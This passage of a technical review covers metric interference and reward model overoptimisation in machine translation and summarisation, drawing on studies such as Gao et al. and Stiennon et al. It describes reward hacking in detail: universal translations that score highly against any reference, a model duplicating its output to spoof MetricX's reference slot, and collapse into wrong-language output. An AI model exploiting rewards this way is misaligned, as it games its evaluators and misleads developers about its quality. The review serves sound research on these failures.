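Choosing outputs by COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. CometKiwi and XCOMET, which belong to the same family as COMET, also rose. BLEURT fell slightly in this language direction, but in the other three, outputs chosen by COMET scored higher than the greedy output on BLEURT, and outputs chosen by BLEURT scored higher than it on COMET.

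These averages could mean that COMET recognises good translations that chrF misses. Pombal and colleagues investigated this by comparing changes on individual sentences. As a control, they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with one ten times larger, without using any metric to choose. COMET and chrF then agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of sentences. When COMET chose among the smaller model's candidates, agreement fell to about 63%, and about a third of the sentences had a higher COMET score but a lower chrF score. Sentences whose chrF score hadn't changed gained almost two COMET points on average. When two ordinary systems differ by that much, people can be expected to prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

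COMET scores shifted in the same way relative to human scores on WMT's 2024 English-to-Chinese translations. This result matters more because disagreement with chrF alone might only reflect chrF's weaknesses.

LLM judges behaved similarly in Chinese-to-English translation. When Prometheus 2, a language model trained for grading, chose the translations, its own average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06 on a five-point scale, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. Using InstructScore, another judge, also raised its own score and lowered COMET and chrF. Each judge scored the other's choices slightly above the greedy output, so the scores from both judges could have shown an improvement that did not appear in COMET or chrF.

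Interference was milder when a metric selected training data, and so influenced only what the model learned from, than when it picked each output directly, as in MBR decoding. Pombal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 80,000 examples that a metric had selected from 10 million. Metrics tended to give higher scores to models trained on data they had selected themselves, but most also scored models trained on selected data above one trained on a random sample. Selecting with CometKiwi even raised chrF and BLEU in all four language directions.

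### Why a related metric is a poor check

As in the earlier best-of-100 example, a second metric overstates the gain if its errors are correlated with those of the first. It can even show a gain when quality has fallen. Suppose that choosing by one metric adds 1 point of undeserved score and lowers true quality by 0.2 points. The metric itself then shows a gain of 0.8. If a second metric's errors are equally large and normally distributed, and have a correlation of ρ with the first metric's errors, it shows:

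gain on the second metric = change in true quality + ρ × undeserved gain on the first

If the second metric's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the metric used to choose the translations, the second metric shows a gain of 0.3, although the translations got worse. It wrongly shows a gain at any correlation above 0.2. Averaging four such metrics doesn't help, because the average gain is still 0.3. Something like this may have happened in the Icelandic experiment.

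Learned translation metrics may make the same errors because most were trained on WMT ratings, so an error that is rare in WMT data is rare in their training data. COMET and CometKiwi are also built on XLM-R, and if XLM-R represents two numbers almost identically, any metric built on it may have trouble telling them apart. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) reports gains that fit this explanation. Choosing among 256 candidates by COMET raised COMET by 8.0 points, CometKiwi by 4.9 and BLEURT by 3.3, while BLEU fell by 0.5. The metrics' scales aren't strictly comparable, and some of the gains may be real, since nobody rated these translations.

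Developers can't tell whether two metrics share errors from how well their scores correlate on ordinary outputs. In the English-to-Chinese data, COMET's segment-level correlation was 0.67 with chrF and 0.56 with CometKiwi, yet when COMET was used to choose the translations, CometKiwi scores rose and chrF scores fell. Two metrics can agree because both track quality or because both use the same reference, and neither is harmful. Developers need to know whether the metrics overrate the same bad outputs, which are rare until a metric is used to select outputs.

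### Evaluating a policy with a related reward model

Developers who train a policy on one reward model may check the result with another. This is a poor check if both models started from the same language model or learned from the same preference data, just as CometKiwi is a poor check on translations chosen by COMET. In RM-Bench, for example, the Skywork and URM reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B both sometimes scored elaborate wrong answers above plainer correct ones. A policy that learned to write such answers from one of these models would probably score well on the other too.

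A different starting model doesn't guarantee independent errors. Eurus RM 7B had the same weakness. Shared errors are also a concern when one LLM judge supplies the preferences for training a reward model and a judge from the same family later grades the policy.

A related reward model can still reveal some exploitation. If its score falls while the training reward rises, the policy is probably exploiting an error that the two models don't share, and the developer should investigate. If both scores rise, the developer can't tell whether the policy has improved or is exploiting a shared error. Human ratings of the policy's latest outputs provide better evidence.

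## Training systems to raise a metric

Since 2003, researchers have trained systems to raise a metric's score. Some of these systems scored higher, but readers noticed no improvement. Others gave hundreds of different sentences the same translation.

### Tuning to BLEU

The statistical translation systems of the early 2000s gave each possible translation several scores, such as one for fluency, and output the translation with the highest weighted sum. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) proposed choosing the weights that gave the best metric score on sentences with known translations. Tuning the weights to BLEU this way became standard.

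A system with only a few adjustable weights can learn to write more or fewer words, even though it can't learn a new way of writing. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, studied a later tuning method called pairwise ranking optimisation, which compares candidate translations of single sentences. Ordinary BLEU is often zero on a single sentence, so the method uses BLEU+1, which adds one to the counts of matching and total word sequences. A ten-word translation with no matching four-word sequence then has a four-word precision of 1/8 instead of 0, and a seven-word translation has 1/5. The smoothing raises precision without changing the brevity penalty, and Nakov and colleagues found that this imbalance partly explained why the tuned systems' translations were too short.

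The same tuning method could also produce extremely long translations, as Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) note in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*. Developers could at least detect both faults by counting words.

### Reinforcement learning on whole outputs

Neural translation systems have millions of adjustable weights, which give training far more ways to raise a score. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, describe two reasons why Ranzato and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning to such systems in 2015. First, the systems were trained to predict the next word but evaluated by BLEU. Second, during ordinary training they always continued from a correct human text, so they didn't learn to recover from their own mistakes, a problem called exposure bias.

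In reinforcement learning, a translation's metric score determines the size of the update that makes it more probable:

change in weights ∝ score × gradient of log P(translation | source)

The rule doesn't need the metric's derivative, so it can be used with BLEU, which isn't differentiable. Shen and colleagues adapted minimum risk training to neural translation in 2016. Their version samples several translations of each sentence and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 within the sample, so one translation can gain probability only if others in the sample lose it.

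When Google used reinforcement learning in its 2016 translation system, BLEU rose but human evaluation didn't reflect the gain, according to the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019). The survey also reports that reinforcement learning had produced some gains in isolated experiments but had trouble improving on stronger systems.

Training on ROUGE had a worse result in summarisation. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2018) used it as a reward, and the model with the highest ROUGE score wrote the summaries that people found least readable.

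### Does the reward matter?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether even the gains in BLEU came from using it as the reward. They trained a German-to-English system with BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU score on a test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

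Their explanation is that training made the system's most probable words even more probable. Suppose a system gives one word a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and every choice earns a reward of 1. If the system samples the likelier word, the update widens the gap between the two words' logits by 0.4 times the learning rate. If it samples the rarer word, the gap narrows by 1.6 times the learning rate. The average change is zero because the system samples the likelier word four times as often. But a translation system rarely gets the same context more than a few times during this training, and on any single try the likelier word has an 80% chance of gaining.

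Choshen and colleagues also simulated how long a good word would take to overtake a bad one. Within 100,000 steps, the best word became the most probable only if it had started in second place. When the real system's first choice was wrong, the right word ranked fourth or lower about half the time. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly helps a system that is already nearly right.

They also proved that minimum risk training in its usual form doesn't maximise the expected reward, because it rescales within each sample. In their example, however, training settles at a reward of about 0.560 and the best possible is 0.5625, so the flaw may matter little in practice.

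Kiegeland and Kreutzer suspected that the constant reward had done well because the system had little left to learn. They took two German-to-English systems, one already trained on a set of talks and the other trained only on WMT data, and applied reinforcement learning to both using the talks. The table gives their BLEU scores on the talks.

| Further training | System familiar with the talks | System new to the talks |
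|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |

No reward made much difference for the system familiar with the talks. For the other system, minimum risk training added 6.7 points, while the constant reward added nothing, even though it sharpened the distribution more than any BLEU reward. Subtracting the running average helped because it made below-average scores negative, so the system learned to avoid some outputs as well as repeat others.

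Sharpening can therefore explain a gain of 0.4 points but not one of 6.7. Neither team asked people to rate the translations, so readers might not notice a gain in BLEU.

### Higher rewards, worse questions

Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, asked people to judge the questions their system wrote. The system reads a passage with a marked answer and writes a question that has that answer. They trained it with two rewards that don't require a human-written question. The fluency reward was based on the probability a separate language model assigned to the question. The relevance reward was based on how well a question-answering system could recover the marked answer.

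Training on both rewards together improved both scores. Three people rated each of 300 questions from 1 to 5. Their average rating fell from 3.34 to 3.05 for fluency and from 3.12 to 2.75 for relevance. Human-written questions scored 4.67 for fluency and 4.72 for relevance.

Training on one reward at a time made the exploits obvious. With the language-model reward, the system kept repeating "according to the writings of the church 's founders", because the repetition was highly predictable. With the question-answering reward, it wrote "who in anglicans ?", which pointed the answering system to the right place in the passage but was not a proper question.

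Hosking and Riedel also trained a network to distinguish human questions from generated ones, and rewarded the system when the network classified its questions as human. In one version, the network kept learning while the system trained, much as developers might retrain a reward model on a policy's latest outputs. With this version and all three rewards, the network classified the system's questions as human more often, but its questions scored only 2.89 for fluency and 2.82 for relevance.

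The rewards had some value as measurements. Across all the rated questions, the question-answering score correlated with human relevance ratings at 0.44, and the language-model score correlated with fluency ratings at 0.36. Both scores identified the worst questions well but didn't separate acceptable questions from good ones. Hosking and Riedel therefore suggest using them to filter outputs instead of training systems to raise them.

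### A favourable result for BLEURT

Learned metrics agreed with people better than BLEU did, so researchers hoped they would also make better rewards. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) tested BLEURT as a reward for translation into English from four languages. For each sentence, the system generated ten candidate translations, and training raised the probability of the one with the best BLEURT score relative to the one with the worst.

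| Source language | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.167 | 0.195 | 30.21 | 28.94 |
| Romanian | 0.069 | 0.077 | 34.11 | 34.17 |
| Russian | 0.086 | 0.155 | 34.20 | 33.07 |
| Japanese | 0.154 | 0.202 | 28.81 | 20.75 |

Shu and colleagues had crowd workers compare 50 pairs of translations for each language except Romanian, with three workers per pair. On coverage (how much of the meaning the translation keeps), workers preferred the BLEURT-trained system in 23% of pairs and the original system in 17%. On adequacy, or accuracy of meaning, the figures were 24% and 22%, and on fluency workers preferred each system equally often. Most of the remaining pairs were ties.

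The coverage result amounts to about 35 wins and 26 losses, though Shu and colleagues call it a clear sign of improvement. If the systems were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 30% of the time. Systems trained on BLEU also beat the original, and by a wider margin on adequacy, 26% to 16%. When workers compared the two kinds of trained system directly, they slightly preferred the ones trained on BLEURT.

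The cases where the two metrics disagreed favour BLEURT more clearly. Shu and colleagues read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than before, ten about the same and five worse. They were assessing their own system, but this is still good evidence that training on BLEURT did more than produce nonsense with high scores. They also noticed that the score could change greatly depending on how a translation got a rare surname wrong.

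### Six metrics as targets

Two years later, Yan and colleagues found much worse behaviour in BLEURT. They used minimum risk training to optimise translation systems for six metrics, one at a time, in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. One of the six, UniTE, is a learned metric built on XLM-R, like COMET. The table shows how the English-to-German scores had changed when each target metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

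| Metric used as target | Change in target | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −176.8% | −79.8% | −574.4% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107.5% | +15.0% | −435.0% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +1.7% | +13.4% |
| UniTE, using only the reference | +19.1% | −31.7% | −11.5% | −0.4% | +2.7% |

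The system trained on BLEURT gave the same German hotel review as its translation of 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. The review praised the hotel's location and its helpful staff, with the word for "helpful" garbled. For another 386 sentences, the system gave a version that differed only in one capital letter. Together the two texts made up 36% of its output.

Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation, because it scores well against almost any reference. The hotel review scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against "a". For comparison, the best English-to-German system in WMT's 2022 competition averaged 0.78 on the same version of BLEURT, according to figures in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

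The collapse extended beyond two frequently repeated texts. Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the translations by their entropy. The 3,003 human translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, as expected when almost all of them are different. The BLEURT-trained system's outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, the same as if it had chosen equally among only 96 texts.

Training on BARTScore produced a cruder exploit. A German-to-English system often wrote "Mallorca!" over and over, and its two most frequent outputs, which differed only in the number of repetitions, accounted for 278 test sentences. When Yan and colleagues used only BARTScore's recall, the probability of the reference given the output, the system instead learned a universal suffix, certain words that could be added to the end of a correct translation without lowering its score.

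### Why some metrics held up better

Yan and colleagues attribute the universal translations partly to the data. The English–German training set contained many similar hotel reviews, so the system could easily produce another one. They suspect that BLEURT's training data, including its artificially altered sentences, caused it to score such text too highly. They think BARTScore failed differently, because it gives high scores to probable text and repeated simple words are easy to predict. Rewarding predictable text had also led Hosking and Riedel's system into a loop.

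Of the metrics that produced any improvement as training targets, BERTScore was the most stable. It compares individual tokens, so a hotel review has little to match in a sentence about politics. Training on COMET or UniTE also avoided collapse but lowered BLEU scores. Yan and colleagues collected no human ratings, so the lower scores could reflect better wording or worse translations. They also warn that several metrics could share a fault, which comparing them would not reveal.

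The metrics are harder to compare because the amount of training differed. BLEURT reached its peak for English to German after 5,750 steps, COMET after 550 and BERTScore after 100. BLEU never rose, because Yan and colleagues had already used it to choose the starting system. Its perfect stability in the table therefore doesn't show how it would behave under strong optimisation.

Training to raise BLEURT caused severe damage only in translation out of English. For German to English, the BLEURT score peaked after 100 steps, and the other metrics stayed fairly steady. Shu and colleagues saw no collapse, perhaps because they tested only translation into English, though they also used a different version of BLEURT and a different training method.

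Yan and colleagues prevented the English-to-German collapse by giving ordinary next-word training 40 to 60% of the weight in the objective. Training on BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET also restored output variety to 11.55 bits. With two metrics, repeating the same output, such as a hotel review, raises the combined score only if that output does well on both.

### Quality estimation as a reward

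All six of those metrics can compare an output with a reference, though BARTScore used only the source when the target language wasn't English. Quality estimators, like reward models, don't need a reference. In an early experiment with such an estimator, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained a network to predict human ratings of translations, then used the predictions as rewards for a translation system. The system improved, although there were only about 1,000 rated translations.

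He and colleagues used much stronger quality estimators, trained on WMT's ratings. Their translation systems generated eight candidates for each source sentence and trained on the one with the highest score. They tested two systems with one version of COMET-QE as the reward, each on language pairs with plentiful training data and on pairs with little. In three of these four settings, the BLEURT score fell at some point while the reward kept rising.

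The estimator had made some severe errors. It gave a correct English translation of a Chinese headline about drinking Red Label whisky a score of 2.84, but gave 5.60 to a version followed by five invented rules, such as never drinking alone. It gave a German translation 4.58, although the task was to translate into English.

The worst collapse occurred when He and colleagues trained NLLB, a model that translates 200 languages, on language pairs with little data. The table gives average scores over four translation directions among English, Ukrainian and Czech. The last row gives the scores when the researchers rejected any candidate that was in the wrong language or had an implausible length.

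| Training of NLLB | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| COMET-QE reward | 73.6 | 41.4 |
| COMET-QE reward, with bad candidates rejected | 79.3 | 65.9 |

COMET rose by 2.4 points while BLEURT fell by 18. The outputs were often in the wrong language, and COMET, like COMET-QE, apparently failed to detect this error, even though it had a reference. A developer who checked only COMET would have seen an improvement. This is an extreme form of the metric interference that Pombal and colleagues described.

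The wrong-language and length errors stayed rare through much of the training and then surged. Repeated selection can produce this pattern. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a fault that always wins, and after each round the system reproduces the fault as often as it occurred among the winners. With eight candidates per sentence, the share of faulty outputs after a round is:

new share = 1 − (1 − old share)⁸

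The share of outputs with the fault rises from 0.1% to 0.8%, then to 6%, 40% and 98%. Real training moves more slowly, because outputs with a fault don't always win and the system only partly adopts the features of the winning outputs. But the calculation shows why a developer who inspects a few hundred outputs early in training could miss a fault that later appears in most outputs.

Rejecting bad candidates fixed most of the problem. Professional translators compared one of the resulting systems, based on the language model LLaMA-2, with its version from before reward training. They rated the trained version as better or equal in 92.5% of cases for English to Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese to English. He et al. caution that their rejection rules can't detect hallucinations, meaning fluent content with no basis in the source.

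### MetricX and the WALAR reward

Later quality estimators had similar faults. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to translate among about 100 languages, using a 2024 version of MetricX as the reward. MetricX scores range from −25 to 0, with 0 the best. For one sentence that was supposed to be translated into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36, an English paraphrase of the source scored −3.08, and a Chinese translation with an invented ending scored −2.05. All three would have passed for good translations. An exact copy of the source could get a perfect score.

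A small Qwen model learned a subtler exploit, which was to write its translation twice. MetricX joins the source, the translation and any reference into one input, so the second copy took the place of the reference and matched the first perfectly. In a preliminary experiment, the model did this in every output. Larger models didn't learn to do it.

Liu and colleagues designed a combined reward, WALAR, to close these gaps. It adds a check of the output's language and a measure of word alignment, which pairs words in the source with words of similar meaning in the output. The alignment score is an F1. Its precision is the number of aligned pairs divided by the output's length, so added content lowers it, and its recall divides by the source's length, so omissions lower it. The full reward is:

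reward = −25, if the output is in the wrong language

reward = MetricX score + 20 × alignment F1, otherwise

Raising the alignment F1 from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 4 points, nearly as much as removing one major error on the MQM scale. Words copied from the source align perfectly with it, so the word-alignment term let models earn points by mixing languages, which the language detector often missed. Liu and colleagues added a second tool that finds and masks the foreign words before the reward is computed.

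They tested the parts of the reward on LLaMAX, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. The quality scores in the table are for translation from seven languages, including English, Arabic and Swahili. The XCOMET scores include a penalty for output in the wrong language. The human reference translations averaged 62 tokens.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
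|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

With MetricX alone as the reward, the model almost stopped translating into the requested language. The training included a KL penalty (β = 0.01), but it was too weak to prevent this.

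The two middle rows also show that flawed translations can score well on a neural metric. With the language check but no alignment score, the model wrote translations that were too long, and spBLEU fell below its starting value, yet this model scored highest on XCOMET. When Liu and colleagues tried different weights for the alignment score, XCOMET and MetricX scores were best with small weights or none. The researchers chose a weight of 20 because it gave the best spBLEU, reasoning that training on one neural metric could inflate scores on the others.

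Across all 1,414 language directions tested, the full reward raised LLaMAX's spBLEU from 17.3 to 19.5 and an LLM judge's average score from 57 to 67 out of 100. Human annotators also preferred the trained model. It won 42% of comparisons and tied 34% for Azerbaijani to Portuguese, and won 51% and tied 39% for English to Kannada. Two directions are a small sample, but the human preferences are better evidence than spBLEU because Liu and colleagues had used spBLEU to design the training.

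### Did learned metrics fail less often but more severely?

In these experiments, learned metrics failed more severely than BLEU and ROUGE, but not clearly less often. No experiment with BLEU or ROUGE produced anything as bad as the hotel review. Training on BLEURT collapsed in some translation directions but not others, training on COMET-QE went wrong in three of four settings, and MetricX was unusable without additional checks.

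Counting failures is misleading because overlap metrics and learned metrics failed in different ways. Training on BLEU, an overlap metric, usually brought no improvement that people could see, while training on learned metrics sometimes brought real improvement and sometimes ruined the system. The older experiments also often optimized the metric less strongly, so their mild results don't prove that overlap metrics are safe targets.

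The severe failures are better explained by how strongly a metric's score depends on the particular source or reference than by whether the metric learned from human ratings. BARTScore wasn't trained on human ratings and collapsed completely, while COMET was and stayed fairly stable when a reference was available. BLEU can't have a universal translation, one text that scores well for every source, because no fixed text can share four-word sequences with thousands of unrelated references. But relying on those matches also prevents BLEU from rewarding a better translation in different words, which limits both the benefits and the damage of training on it.

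Reward models, like COMET-QE and MetricX in these experiments, have no reference to provide this tie. The danger remains even when training starts from a fluent language model. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Without a KL penalty, the model easily reached high rewards, but its text became less natural.

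The translation researchers could use a program to check whether a translation was in the right language and about the right length. These two checks removed much of the damage caused by training to raise a metric, though they couldn't catch a fluent sentence that passed both but had the wrong meaning. Chatbot developers often have no equally simple test of whether an essay is insightful or advice is sound.

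## Reward models under increasing optimisation

Experiments that trained systems with metrics mostly compared a system before and after training. Reward model researchers have more often varied the strength of optimisation and measured quality at each level, which shows where quality stops improving and how quickly it then falls.

### ROUGE and a reward model side by side

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) optimised summaries for ROUGE and for reward models in the same way and asked people to judge the results. They used Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster. Labellers chose the better summary in almost 65,000 pairs, and the researchers trained reward models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on these choices.

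Moderate training on these reward models worked well. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the authors' summaries. Part of the gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the figure for the larger policy trained on a reward model by about five points, to roughly 65%.

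To find out how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before the summaries got worse, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies on an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter version, each with a different KL penalty. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased further, labellers liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted that they would keep improving. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

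The main policies ended at a KL divergence of 14 to 18 nats from their starting models (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). A policy at about 250 nats wrote strange summaries. For a post about a broken fridge, it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer", followed by swearing and a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a job, a flatmate and old scars reused much of this wording, though each still gave the rough gist of its post.

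A test with altered summaries revealed a related fault. The posts came from a forum for embarrassing stories, and their writers weren't asking for advice. Yet 66% of the time, the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added to the end. The larger reward model did so 26% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with three reward models by using each to select the best of up to 2,048 candidate summaries per post. Selection by ROUGE peaked with fewer candidates than selection by any of the reward models, and labellers liked its best result much less. In 2019, Böhm and colleagues had similarly found that people preferred summaries from a policy trained on a learned reward to those from one trained on ROUGE. But ROUGE was a weak baseline by then. According to Gehrmann, rewards based on similarity of meaning had already led to much less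 reward hacking than overlap metrics.

### Agreement on the trained policy's summaries

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often each score agreed with a labeller about which of two summaries from the same model was better. The table gives agreement in per cent.

| Score | 1.3B model, imitation only | 6.7B model, imitation only | 6.7B model, trained on human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6 | 70.8 | 60.4 |
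| 6.7B reward model | 70.8 | 69.7 | 62.3 |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8 | 67.5 | 57.4 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 | 56.9 | 49.9 |
| Length (longer is better) | 54.4 | 56.9 | 55.8 |

ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell to chance (49.9%, with a standard error of 2.1 points) on the feedback-trained policy's summaries, where preferring the longer summary matched their choices more often. But the labellers also agreed less with one another, probably because the summaries were closer in quality. Their agreement above chance halved, from 20.8 points to 10.4. If ROUGE's agreement above chance had also halved, it would have matched the labellers about 53.5% of the time. That is less than two standard errors above the observed rate, so these figures only weakly suggest that ROUGE itself became less valid.

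The larger reward model kept about the same share of its advantage over chance as the labellers kept of theirs, even though the policy had been trained on its scores. At this level of optimisation, it was still useful for evaluating that policy's outputs.

### A reward model in place of people

Mapping such curves in detail would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. The researchers then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, called proxies, on those labels.

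They optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which the policy never saw. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

R is the average gain in gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve and differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain.

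For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence depends only on the number of candidates:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With 148 candidates, for example, the KL divergence is 5.00 − 0.99, or about 4, so d is 2. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain is 2 × (1 − 0.25 × 2) = 1 standard deviation. This is the highest gain possible with these constants, because the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2. The table continues the example, using α = 0.6 and β = 0.25 for reinforcement learning. All four constants are invented for illustration.

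| KL divergence | Candidates needed for best-of-n | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 148 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 64 | – | – | 0.64 |

In this example, best-of-n has lost all its gain at a KL divergence where reinforcement learning is near its peak. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. They therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the methods looked much more alike.

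Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies gave higher peaks and slower declines. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same for all proxy sizes, while β shrank steadily as the proxies grew. A small change in β moves the peak a lot, because the reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. If β drops from 0.25 to 0.20 in the example above, the highest gain rises from 1.01 to 1.48, and the KL divergence at the peak rises from 16 to 55.

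More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made almost no difference, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons clearly improved the proxy.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy more. It started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is some evidence against the worry that stronger policies find more exploits, though the comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards.

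Gao and colleagues relate the two constants, α and β, to different forms of Goodhart's law. As in the earlier calculation with normal errors, random error in the proxy can't make the gold score fall, though it does lower α. They attribute the fall, and most of β, to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy's responses become unlike those the proxy was trained on.

### When the gold standard is wrong

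The gold score is itself the output of a reward model, so it can be wrong. Gao and colleagues asked a policy, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of 30,000 was a rambling definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, even though it is a worse answer to the riddle.

Metric interference is also likely, because the gold model and the proxies use the same kind of language model and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. Human approval could therefore peak earlier than the gold score and fall further. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, and that their experiment leaves out a second source of overoptimisation, the difference between what labellers choose and what people want.

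The human judgements collected by Stiennon and colleagues support the curve's general shape, since labellers' preferences also rose and then fell, but don't confirm the exact formulas.

### Tests on newer models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and examined the effect of the amount of training data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters. The proxies, built from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and then used to select from up to 8,192 responses per prompt.

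Their theory treats the problem as choosing the best of many options whose quality follows a normal distribution. It puts an upper limit on the improvement that any method can achieve:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If σ and p are both 1, the gain is at most 3.8 with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%. The formula also suggests a point beyond which more optimisation can't raise the limit, at a KL divergence of about 7 with 600 comparisons and about 13 with 300,000.

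In the experiments, the highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variance, but a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Both fit far better than curves proportional to M or its square root. The pattern persisted when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

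This test is more modern, but it still used a reward model as the standard of quality, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. They leave human preferences and policy training to future work. Newer kinds of reward model may not remove the problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) covers generative reward models, which write out an assessment as LLM judges do, and concludes that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make them more robust to overoptimisation.

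On questions with checkable answers, researchers can compare reward with correctness without relying on raters or a gold model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* made this comparison and found no growing gap, but it covered only 100 training steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), another survey, notes that the evidence on rewards that need little human labelling comes mainly from mathematics and code, where outcomes are easy to check. This evidence is therefore a poor guide to advice or essays, where developers rely more on reward models.

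### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used the Reddit summaries to test DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with seven settings for how far the policy could move from its starting point. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's summaries beat the human-written ones.

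Quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Policies with loose KL limits often peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic curve in d, so the fit doesn't show that the two kinds of training fail for the same reason.

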